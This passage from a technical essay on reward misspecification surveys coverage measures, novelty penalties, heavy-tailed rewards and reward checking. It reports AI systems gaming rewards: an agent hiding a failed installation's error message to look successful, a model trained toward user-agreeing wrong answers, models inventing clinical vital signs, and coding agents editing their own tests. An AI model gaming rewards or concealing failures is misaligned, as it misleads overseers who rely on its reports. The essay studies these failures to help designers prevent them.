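Many systems drop improbable tokens when they sample, for example by keeping only the 50 most probable at each step. This shrinks the support to about 10^170 strings, but its boundary depends on a setting that someone probably chose to make the text fluent. Similarly, the chi-squared bound from the previous section applies to any new policy here but is often useless. An ordinary answer of 100 tokens, each with a base probability of 0.4, has a total probability of about 10^-40, so a policy that always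 gave this answer would have a divergence of about 10^40.

For an agent, the support is the set of histories that can occur when the base policy acts in its environment. A history includes everything the agent has seen and done, such as instructions, commands, file contents and error messages. Whole histories almost never repeat, because two runs can diverge at any step. Suppose two runs on the same task that have matched so far always have a 90% chance of matching at the next step. The chance that they match for 50 steps is about 0.5%, and the chance that they match for 200 steps is below one in a billion. If the screen shows the time, they may differ from the first step.

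Comparing the agent's current state instead, as in the grid, works if the state includes everything that affects the reward and what happens next. But an agent built on a language model chooses its actions by reading its history, and the true reward may depend on how the agent reached its result. Two runs can end with identical files even though the agent read someone's private messages in one of them to find out what to write. Omitting this from the state makes states repeat more often, but it also removes a difference that matters to the designer. Any usable definition of coverage has to treat some different histories as the same, and someone has to decide which ones.

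### Probability thresholds

Counting a string as covered only if its total probability exceeds some small threshold is a simple fix, but it mostly measures length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003 and one of 1,000 tokens about 10^-46. A threshold low enough to admit the longer answer would also admit many short nonsensical strings.

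Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all correct answers to a question. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and define *empirical support* as the set of questions for which a model produces at least one verified answer in a fixed number of samples, n. If each sample succeeds with probability s, the question enters the set with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n

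For s = 1/1,000, this probability is 23% with 256 samples and 98% with 4,096. Because the border depends on the number of samples, Wu and colleagues compare models only at equal sample counts.

Their measure shows changes that average accuracy does not. Of 3,404 questions, ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model after long reinforcement learning, and its base model both solved 2,388. The trained model solved 48 that the base model missed, but missed 175 that the base model solved. On a leg-counting task, an earlier version of the trained model succeeded on 28% of questions in one attempt, against 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and the trained model 30%.

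Empirical support is less suited to deciding where a reward is right, because it assumes the verifier's judgments are correct. If the verifier is the designed reward, any wrong answers it accepts count as support. Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances can matter when many answers are sampled. Suppose the model cannot solve a question, but the verifier wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of its answers. The question then has a 2.5% chance of being counted as supported with 256 samples and a 56% chance with 8,192.

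A designer can still use a threshold to judge how rare an error has to be before it stops mattering. A system that generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward has a 63% chance of generating at least one answer of a kind that occurs once in 500. If the reward overrates that kind of answer, the system will often choose it. A check of 20 typical answers would probably miss the error.

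### Convex hulls and densities

If each situation is represented by a list of numbers, a new situation can count as covered without exactly matching an old one. One definition counts a point as covered if it lies in the *convex hull* of the data, the set of all weighted averages of the recorded points. For a single number, the hull is the range from the lowest recorded value to the highest.

When each situation is described by many numbers, a new situation almost never falls inside the convex hull of the recorded ones. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of recorded points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100 that is about 10^13 points, and for d = 512 it is more than 10^74.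 This happens because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary, as the appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so nearly every new point is extreme in some direction.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They used a trained network to represent each image by 512 numbers, then kept a random selection of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test images lay in the hull of about a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. Image classifiers still do well on test images outside the hull, so being outside it is not a sign that a model will fail. *Over-parameterization* (2022) adds that test images lie only a limited distance outside the hull, which suggests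 that an image's distance from the hull is more informative than whether it lies inside.

The hull can also include actions that are far from any in the data. If a record contains only insulin doses of 1 and 9 units, a dose of 5 lies in the hull even though nobody has tried a dose close to it.

A *density*, which measures how tightly the data are packed around each point, would reveal that gap. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. If a one-to-one function f gives each point x a new coordinate f(x), then in one dimension

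new density at f(x) = old density at x / |f′(x)|

Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density.

A Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has density 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, so the second point looks 90 times rarer. Replacing each x with the share of the distribution below it moves the two points to 0.5 and 0.9987 and makes the distribution uniform, with density 1 everywhere. The second point no longer looks rare, even though the change loses no information, since x can be calculated from its new coordinate. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the points by density, even if the original density is known perfectly.

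Unlike density, the probability of a region is the same in both descriptions, with 0.13% of the distribution beyond the second point. But someone has to choose the region. The same choice arises for text. Strings have probabilities instead of densities, but the result still depends on which strings are counted as one. Suppose a model gives answer A half of the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, and answer B 1% of the time, always in the same words. B is 20 times as common as any single wording of A, but A is 50 times as common as B when all its wordings are counted together.

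Le Lan and Dinh favour dividing one density by another, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor and so leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio d/μ in the chi-squared bound has this property. It compares a particular new policy with the base policy, so it can show how far the new policy has moved from the base without a general definition of unusual text.

### Overlap in long sequences

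Such a ratio becomes harder to keep within bounds as sequences grow longer. Statisticians met this problem when they compared treated and untreated patients using many measurements of each. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines *strict overlap*, the assumption that patients with any given set of measurements have at least a probability η of receiving the treatment and at least η of not receiving it. The paper does not discuss language models, but its mathematics applies if the old and new policies replace the two treatment groups. If equal numbers of runs from both policies are mixed, strict overlap means that nobody who sees a whole run can be more than 1 − η sure which policy produced it. With η = 0.05, the ratio d/μ must stay between 1/19 and 19.

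Strict overlap puts a ceiling on the KL divergence between the two policies' runs:

KL ≤ (1 − 2η) · log( (1 − η) / η )

This is 2.65 for η = 0.05, however long the runs are. The divergence of a whole run is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given what came before, so a run of 100 tokens can average 0.0265 per token, while a run of 10,000 tokens can average only 0.000265.

Suppose that at each token the old policy chooses evenly between two options, and the new one takes the first option 54% of the time. The divergence per token is 0.0032, so the total divergence exceeds the ceiling after about 830 tokens. Few readers would notice this change in a paragraph, but it rules out strict overlap for a long document.

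Discarding the runs without overlap, which statisticians call trimming, doesn't rescue the comparison. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of runs left is at most

(1 − accuracy) / η

where "accuracy" is how often the best possible classifier identifies the policy behind a run. After 10,000 choices of the kind just described, simply counting how often the first option occurs identifies the policy in 99.997% of cases. Trimming at η = 0.05 would leave less than 0.1% of the runs.

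Overlap in a short summary of each run is enough if, given the summary, the rest of the run provides no more information about which policy produced it. For example, if the new policy differs only in the length of its answers, overlap in length is enough. This condition is hard to meet because training a language model usually changes many behaviors at once. An alternative is to assume that the outcome depends only on a few properties of the run. Measuring coverage in the reward's own features is based on this assumption.

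### Distance in a learned representation

A trained network already groups texts by giving similar internal representations to those it processes in similar ways. One can measure how far a new answer's representation lies from those of familiar answers and subtract a penalty for that distance from the answer's reward. Both methods described below use reward models learned from human preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about designed rewards.

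Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to compress each answer. The training favours a representation that predicts which of two answers people prefer and discards other information about the text. The reference answers come from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. If these answers have mean representation m and covariance matrix Σ, a new answer with representation s lies at the distance

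D = √( (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m) )

The Mahalanobis distance D measures deviations relative to the spread of the data. A deviation of 2 counts as 2 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as 20 where it is 0.1. During reinforcement learning, the language model receives its reward minus γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked GPT-4 to label answers as hacked if they were too cautious, beside the point, or wordy and repetitive. The answers it labelled as hacked had much larger distances than the others. GPT-4 also judged which of two models gave the better answer. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the model with the distance penalty won, tied and lost for Llama2-7B, when both models used the InfoRM reward.

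| Prompts | Against no penalty | Against a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | 28.6 / 43.8 / 27.6 | 40.6 / 40.8 / 18.6 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3 / 40.6 / 18.1 | 31.5 / 41.2 / 27.3 |

The penalty helped most on the two sets of safety prompts, where the language model still learned to exploit InfoRM. On the other two sets, Miao and colleagues saw no clear hacking even without the penalty, and adding it made little difference. It still did better on those sets than the KL penalty on token probabilities, which also holds back useful changes.

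These results depend heavily on the representation and the measure of distance. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. In InfoRM's representation, Euclidean and cosine distance did not clearly separate the hacked answers in a test with Llama2-7B. The same formula may therefore not work on a different network. The evidence also relies on GPT-4 to label the hacking and judge the answers, and GPT-4's instructions covered only known kinds of hacking.

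### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure unfamiliarity by how badly a second network does at a prediction task. They apply this measure to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. As N grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

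Their method freezes the reward model and takes the output of one of its inner layers as a target. It trains a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce that output on typical answers. On unfamiliar answers the predictor should do worse, so its squared error can serve as a measure of novelty. The system then chooses the answer with the highest value of

reward − λ · (prediction error)²

This reverses an exploration bonus from online learning that uses prediction error instead of counts.

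In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per question. Yu, Wu and Block trained the predictor only on answers to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on other GSM8K questions, on the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, which includes tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

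| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus novelty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Low novelty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the loss from taking more samples, though accuracy still fell by 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward and picking the least novel answer worked better than combining the reward with the novelty measure. This resembles the hopper experiments, where staying near recorded behaviour was enough to do well under wrong rewards. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward gained less than one point over the novelty measure alone at N = 512.

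The choice of target mattered here too. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's inner layer, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9%. The two versions with the lowest prediction error reached 80.2% and 78.4%, while four simpler ones with about twice the error did better, at 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that a predictor can become good enough to reproduce the target's output for unfamiliar answers as well, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

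In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also didn't use the required format for the final number, so the penalty may have reacted to the format rather than the faulty arithmetic. If so, a wrong answer in the right format could have escaped the penalty.

### Whether a rough measure is good enough

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs have a basic flaw. A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so it may not learn the features that distinguish them from everything else, and its representation of an unfamiliar input can look normal. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as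 more unusual than a random picture from the familiar classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Using the classifier's own uncertainty fails for a different reason. A picture that shows two familiar objects makes it unsure although nothing is unfamiliar, while a foreign picture can produce a confident answer. In a language test, Li, Lu and colleagues took a model that classifies how two sentences are related and gave it pairs from two other data sets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar pairs, the detectors also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from one foreign set and 92% from the other. (The first of these, SNLI, poses the same task with different sentences, so treating it as familiar may do no harm.)

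Larger models and more data reduce the errors only slowly, and choosing which features to compare helps only if one knows what to look for. When Li, Lu and colleagues selected the features that best distinguished one foreign set of images, detection of other foreign sets got worse. Similarly, tuning a measure on known kinds of reward hacking could make it worse at detecting a new kind.

Offline methods also use disagreement among several models. This disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even for inputs unlike those data. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a pessimistic reward from it. If the models' scores for an answer follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the pessimistic reward is μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty in training. They stress that the result is only as informative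 as the estimated uncertainty. With five models, the estimate of σ² typically has an error of about 71%. A reward written as a formula gives no spread of scores from which to estimate σ².

Defenders of these measures can reply that a penalty can miss some unfamiliar answers and still work, as long as it is larger, on the whole, for the bad answers that the reward overrates than for the good ones competing with them. Results with best-of-N sampling support this reply. At N = 512, the novelty penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on familiar kinds of question, and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, for which the predictor had no training. In the study by Miao and colleagues, using a penalty also improved results on safety prompts, though this finding relies on GPT-4's judgement.

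The reply holds for hacking that looks unusual, such as rambling or excessively cautious answers. But neither study shows that a small distance or a small prediction error makes a reward trustworthy. If a designed reward counts references, for example, an answer with invented references can resemble familiar answers in length, tone and format, so both measures might leave its high reward unchanged. The designed reward also has no inner layer to provide a representation, so the designer would have to take one from another network, which neither study tested.

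A designer can test such a penalty on answers whose true quality is known, including some that exploit the reward without looking odd. Selecting answers by the penalty alone, as Yu, Wu and Block did, serves as a control, just as training on wrong rewards does.

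## Checking the reward inside the covered region

The penalty for thin data shrinks with each visit to a situation, but an error in the reward formula stays the same size. A penalty of c/√n is 0.1c after 100 visits and 0.01c after 10,000. If c = 1 and the designed reward is 0.5 too high, the penalty offsets the error only through the fourth visit, and after that the agent overrates the situation.

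Random noise in the recorded rewards does average out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance between the recorded average and the true reward after n visits is √(1/n + 0.5²). The distance is 0.71 after 4 visits, 0.51 after 100 and 0.5001 after 10,000, so nearly all the benefit of more data comes from the first hundred visits.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary who can replace a share ε of the records. Even when the data cover everything, the paper's bound on the learner's loss has a term proportional to ε that no amount of data removes. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs. At least one of them supplies no more than 1% of the data, so an adversary who alters 0.1% of all rewards can falsify a tenth of the rewards for that pair. The learner then cannot tell whether the pair is better than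 the alternatives. A misspecified formula can do the same without an adversary, because it gives the wrong value on every visit to the same situations. The paper also shows that without full coverage, no learner can adapt to an unknown ε, and a designer rarely knows what share of the labels is wrong.

### Rewards that are right on average

Designers often reward something that usually accompanies good behaviour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and found that at least 13 did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising lane changes. In most traffic such a reward agrees with the true one. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. Any large driving dataset would contain that situation, and adding more examples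 of it would not change the penalty.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat race from the first section. An agent was trained to play CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

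Whether the lagoon was covered depends on which data are counted. Recordings of people racing would probably show little prolonged circling, so a penalty for departing from human play might have kept the boat on the course. But the agent gathered its own data as it trained, and by the end it had circled so often that the lagoon would have been one of the best-covered places in the game, measured by visits. The recorded scores there were also accurate, since the game awards points for those targets.

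### Rare situations that training makes common

A reward can be accurate on almost everything the base policy does and still do great harm, because training changes which outputs are common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show this with a model that writes either a good output or one of several bad ones. For example, the true reward might be 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, while the designed reward is 0 for the good output and +1 for a bad one. If the base policy writes a bad output 1% of the time, the designed reward is right for the other 99%, and its mean squared error is only 0.04.

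Training with a KL penalty of strength β ideally multiplies each output's probability by exp(designed reward / β) and then rescales. The share of bad outputs becomes

0.01 · e^(1/β) / ( 0.99 + 0.01 · e^(1/β) )

This is 60% for β = 0.2 and 99.6% for β = 0.1. Every bad output was in the support from the beginning.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also bound the shortfall against a model trained on the true reward, with the KL penalty included in both scores:

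shortfall ≤ C · V / (2β)

Here V is the variance of the difference between the two rewards on the outputs used for checking. C is the largest ratio, over all blends of the two rewards, between an output's probability after training on the blend and its probability among the checked outputs. With β = 0.1 and checks on the base policy's outputs, V is 0.04 but C is almost 100. The bound is then about 20, which is loose given that the actual shortfall is 1.45. The large C still shows why a low error is not enough, since the error was measured on outputs that no longer represent what the model writes.

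They found the same pattern with a language model answering trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and a judge model was instructed to reward agreement with the user. Before training, the model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions. Optimising for the judge's reward raised its error rate to 37.7%.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses which outputs gain probability during training and finds that some reward errors are harmless or even useful. For instance, underrating a mediocre output can speed up learning, because the policy can otherwise get stuck producing such outputs for a long time. An average error counts these cases along with the harmful ones, which is one more reason not to judge a reward by its average error.

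### Extreme rewards under a KL penalty

With some rewards, even a tiny KL divergence allows an enormous gain in designed reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) traces this to *heavy tails*. A reward has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax), with a > 0, as x grows.

Their construction moves a total probability of c/t onto outputs whose designed reward exceeds t. The average then rises by at least about c, however large t is. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

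(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(reward > t) )

The table works this out for c = 10. The heavy tail has P(reward > t) = 1/t³ and the light one has e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Probability moved | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.0024 | 10,000,000 |

Under the heavy tail, the policy gains at least about 10 points of designed reward while its KL divergence from the base policy approaches zero. If the error causes the extreme rewards and the true reward has a light tail, the policy's average true reward falls back to the base policy's level in the same limit. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is likely to reach a similar result if the trainer caps the divergence at a fixed value, but they are less sure it will with a fixed penalty.

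The last column shows that the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues would reject these policies. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for Rényi divergences, which are closely related to chi-squared. For a class of reward tails that includes some heavy ones, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits how much the designed reward can rise. The designed reward can still be wrong within that limit.

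Light tails are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails. In their counterexample without independence, the true reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. An output with a designed reward above 6 is then about a million times as likely to be a middling one with a large positive error as an excellent one, so selecting for the highest scores yields mostly middling outputs.

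Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two learned reward models, and the tails looked mostly light. A designed reward with a fixed range, such as pass or fail, cannot have a heavy tail, but a game score or a trading profit can. Capping the reward removes this danger, but an agent trading on capped profits then has no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss.

### What the designer cannot see

Checking more runs does not help if the evaluator can't see what matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people who compare an agent's runs but observe only part of each. In one example, an agent fails to install some software and hides the error message. An evaluator who assumes the installation worked because no error appears prefers this run to one that fails openly. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons lead to a policy that looks best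 to the evaluator. If that policy isn't the best, it makes its results look better than they are, does worse at the task to make a good impression, or both. Their theorem concerns rewards learned from comparisons, but a designer who approves a reward formula after watching the resulting behaviour can be misled in the same way.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides detailed evidence from simulated robots. It introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the result. Each environment has a hand-written reward, which the language model does not see. Two raters watched 257 clips of trained policies and scored how fully each policy completed its task. For most clips, they also scored how natural the behaviour looked. Both raters were study authors who knew its purpose but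 not which system had produced each clip.

In HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. The hand-written reward for walking combines upright posture, a speed close to 1 metre per second and low effort. Of 67 learned policies, 9 exceeded 75% of the hand-written reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. To test whether training was the cause, the researchers scripted two policies. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. The formula therefore rewards such movements whether they are learned or scripted.

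In Assistax, a simulated robot arm assists a patient. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the hand-written reward, which includes terms for contact force, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN. That is about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. Each Assistax policy trained for 20 million simulated steps and each HumanoidBench policy for 1 million, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation.

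The next table compares the raters' completion scores with the benchmark's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives rank correlations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Suite | Clips | Correlation | Mean benchmark score | Mean human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World MT10 | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
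| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Meta-World consists of tasks such as opening a drawer, where success is easy to see. The low correlations in Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have opposite causes. Raters were too generous on Assistax because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench, raters were much harsher than the benchmark because its reward gives credit for upright forward movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling. A designer could not tell from the correlation alone whether to change the reward or the camera view.

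Some of these figures are fragile because they come from only two raters. The raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion, based on only 24 shared clips, and 0.54 for naturalness, based on only 17. The interval for Assistax starts at zero. The HumanoidBench finding is firmer, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

Replacing the raters with a model would not have solved the problem. On high-scoring policies, a vision-language model's completion ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human ratings. A system that uses such a judge to choose between its best policies therefore bases that choice on the judge's least reliable ratings.

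The study also measured the distance between the rewards written by the language model and the hand-written ones, using states that competent policies visit. This distance had almost no correlation with the resulting policies' benchmark scores (−0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo). A relationship might still appear over a wider range of distances, since most of these rewards were already much closer to the hand-written ones than random rewards were.

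### Support as a necessary condition

A defender of the offline theory can reply that a wrong reward in a well-covered state does not contradict it, because nobody offered data support as proof that a reward is correct. Li and colleagues point out that the theory's performance guarantees apply only when the recorded rewards are the true ones. They describe single-policy coverage as a condition that is necessary, in the worst case, for matching the best policy.

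The reply is correct about the theorems, but accepting it means giving up the half of the rule that a designer would most like to use, which is that the reward can be trusted inside the covered region. If the theory assumes that rewards are correct there, it cannot also be the reason for trusting them. A designer who has plenty of data still needs separate evidence that the reward is correct.

Data support is still useful as a warning about the region outside the data. For a designed reward, the warning mostly concerns the consequences of actions, since a reward formula can be correct where there are no data, as the cheetah's reward for jumping was. Inside the covered region, positively biased data can make up for a wrong reward, but a count of visits does not reveal this bias.

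### Scripted probes

A designer can test a reward formula before training by writing down a few runs whose ranking is obvious and computing their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could do the calculation for nine published driving rewards, and seven of them gave the crashing car a higher return.

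A stricter version asks how much risk the reward accepts. Let p be the share of trips that must succeed before driving is as good as staying parked:

return(parked) = p · return(arrival) + (1 − p) · return(crash)

If the returns are 0 for staying parked, 10 for arriving and −5 for crashing, p is one third, so the reward favours driving even if almost two trips in three end in a crash. To make one crash in 10,000 trips the limit, the return for a crash would have to be −99,990. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. The strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply.)

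The runs have to be ones that a flawed reward could easily misrank. During the development of one method in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a program checked whether each of roughly 600 new rewards gave an expert policy a higher return than a random one, and it rejected none. A better test includes a run that resembles the feared behaviour, such as the backwards hop. If a trained agent has already done something undesirable, Knox and colleagues suggest changing its run as little as possible to remove that behaviour and computing both returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

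For longer lists of comparisons, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a summary score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) computes it for pairs of runs as

(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y) )

where the reward and a person agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, while X and Y count the pairs that only the reward or only the person ranks as equal. With 19 agreements, one disagreement and no ties, the score is 0.9. But the one disagreement might be the choice between parking and crashing, so the designer should also read the list of disagreements.

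### Searching for high-scoring bad behaviour

Probes find only the flaws the designer thought to test for. Training a policy on the reward, without deploying it, can reveal others. In the example where 1% of the base policy's outputs are bad, a designer would have to label 299 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. After training with β = 0.2, labeling four is enough.

The trained policy may concentrate on the most overrated outputs, so its usual outputs may not reveal smaller flaws in the reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore also label outputs that the policy writes less often. Their method, *envelope sampling*, draws each output in proportion to the highest probability it could get from training on any reward within a set distance of the current one. In the trivia experiment, about half of the outputs drawn were wrong answers. Correcting the judge's reward on 256 of these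 draws reduced the model's error after training to 2.1%, compared with more than 33% when the 256 draws came from the base model.

They also tried the method on a rubric for clinical notes, which gave credit for recording vital signs and so encouraged the model to invent them. A language model revised the rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. When the eight notes came from the base model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose during training from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. The labels came from another language model, not from physicians.

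Designers can use the failures they find to help detect new ones. For robot policies that learn from imagined video, *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) trains an auditor on actions that had a high predicted reward but a poor result when the robot carried them out. The auditor then estimates the risk that the reward for a new action is too high. Its training cases need real outcomes, so it will also miss any flaw that those outcomes do not record.

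### Measuring what video hides

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their driving rewards by trial and error, judging them by what their agents did. This can correct only faults that the team can observe. A designer can print the simulator's measurements of contact force, speed and the direction a robot faces next to each clip. Recording the peak as well as the average is important because a force of 3,000 newtons in one step of a 1,000-step run adds only 3 newtons to the average.

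The limits should come from outside the reward. For the scratching robot, the researchers cited an international standard that sets limits for contact between robots and people, so their verdict did not depend on the hand-written formula. They also recommend giving a model that judges videos any relevant quantities that are not visible in the video, such as velocity when the task is about speed. For software agents, the equivalent is a complete log of commands and their error output, including any changes that a coding agent made to its own tests.

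## Identifying rewards that stay correct far from the data

Some rewards, such as a reward for checkmate in chess, remain correct in situations that nobody has recorded. Most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, but the rules define checkmate for every arrangement of the pieces, so the reward is as reliable in new positions as in recorded ones. Using it only in recorded positions would exclude most of an agent's wins.

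A reward for capturing pieces, by contrast, would match the result in most recorded games, because players with more pieces usually win. But a player can also win by sacrificing the queen, and an agent trained on this reward would avoid doing so.

The first reward computes the goal's *defining condition*, which makes an outcome a success, while the second computes a *correlate*, which accompanied success in past cases. The score in the boat race is a correlate, and so are the terrain penalties in the six-cell world, which stand in for harm to the robot. A reward of 10 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for any damage to the robot, would have scored the lava route correctly if someone had inspected the tyres for damage.

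Data alone cannot distinguish a reward that defines the goal from one that merely agreed with it in every recorded case, because both have a correlation of 1 with the true reward on those cases. The chi-squared bound of Laidlaw and colleagues gives no guarantee for either once the policy visits a state-action pair that the base policy never visits. The case for trusting a definition on such pairs has to come from what its formula computes.

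### Proof checkers as rewards

The clearest example comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs. Its kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The kernel does not compare a proof with earlier ones, so it checks strange proofs by the same rules as familiar ones. A designer can turn this check into a reward by giving 1 for an accepted proof of a chosen statement and 0 for anything else.

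In 2026 AI systems produced many proofs unlike any earlier ones. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an internal model and released Lean proofs alongside them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's blog as having "full confidence" in the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026), more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

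These proofs would count as far outside the data under any measure of coverage based on earlier ones. A novelty penalty would have lowered their reward, even though the kernel's check was as reliable for them as for a textbook exercise.

### What an accepted proof leaves open

A formal statement can miss the intention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

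aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would only keep an agent from earning the reward, because a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement. A statement that is too easy to prove does more harm. If the designer had typed contradictory conditions, such as n ≥ 3 and n < 3, the theorem would hold trivially and any agent could collect the reward.

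Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove a conjecture about multiplicities that has been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said otherwise. Still, a reward based only on whether the Lean code passed would have given the corollary and the conjecture the same score.

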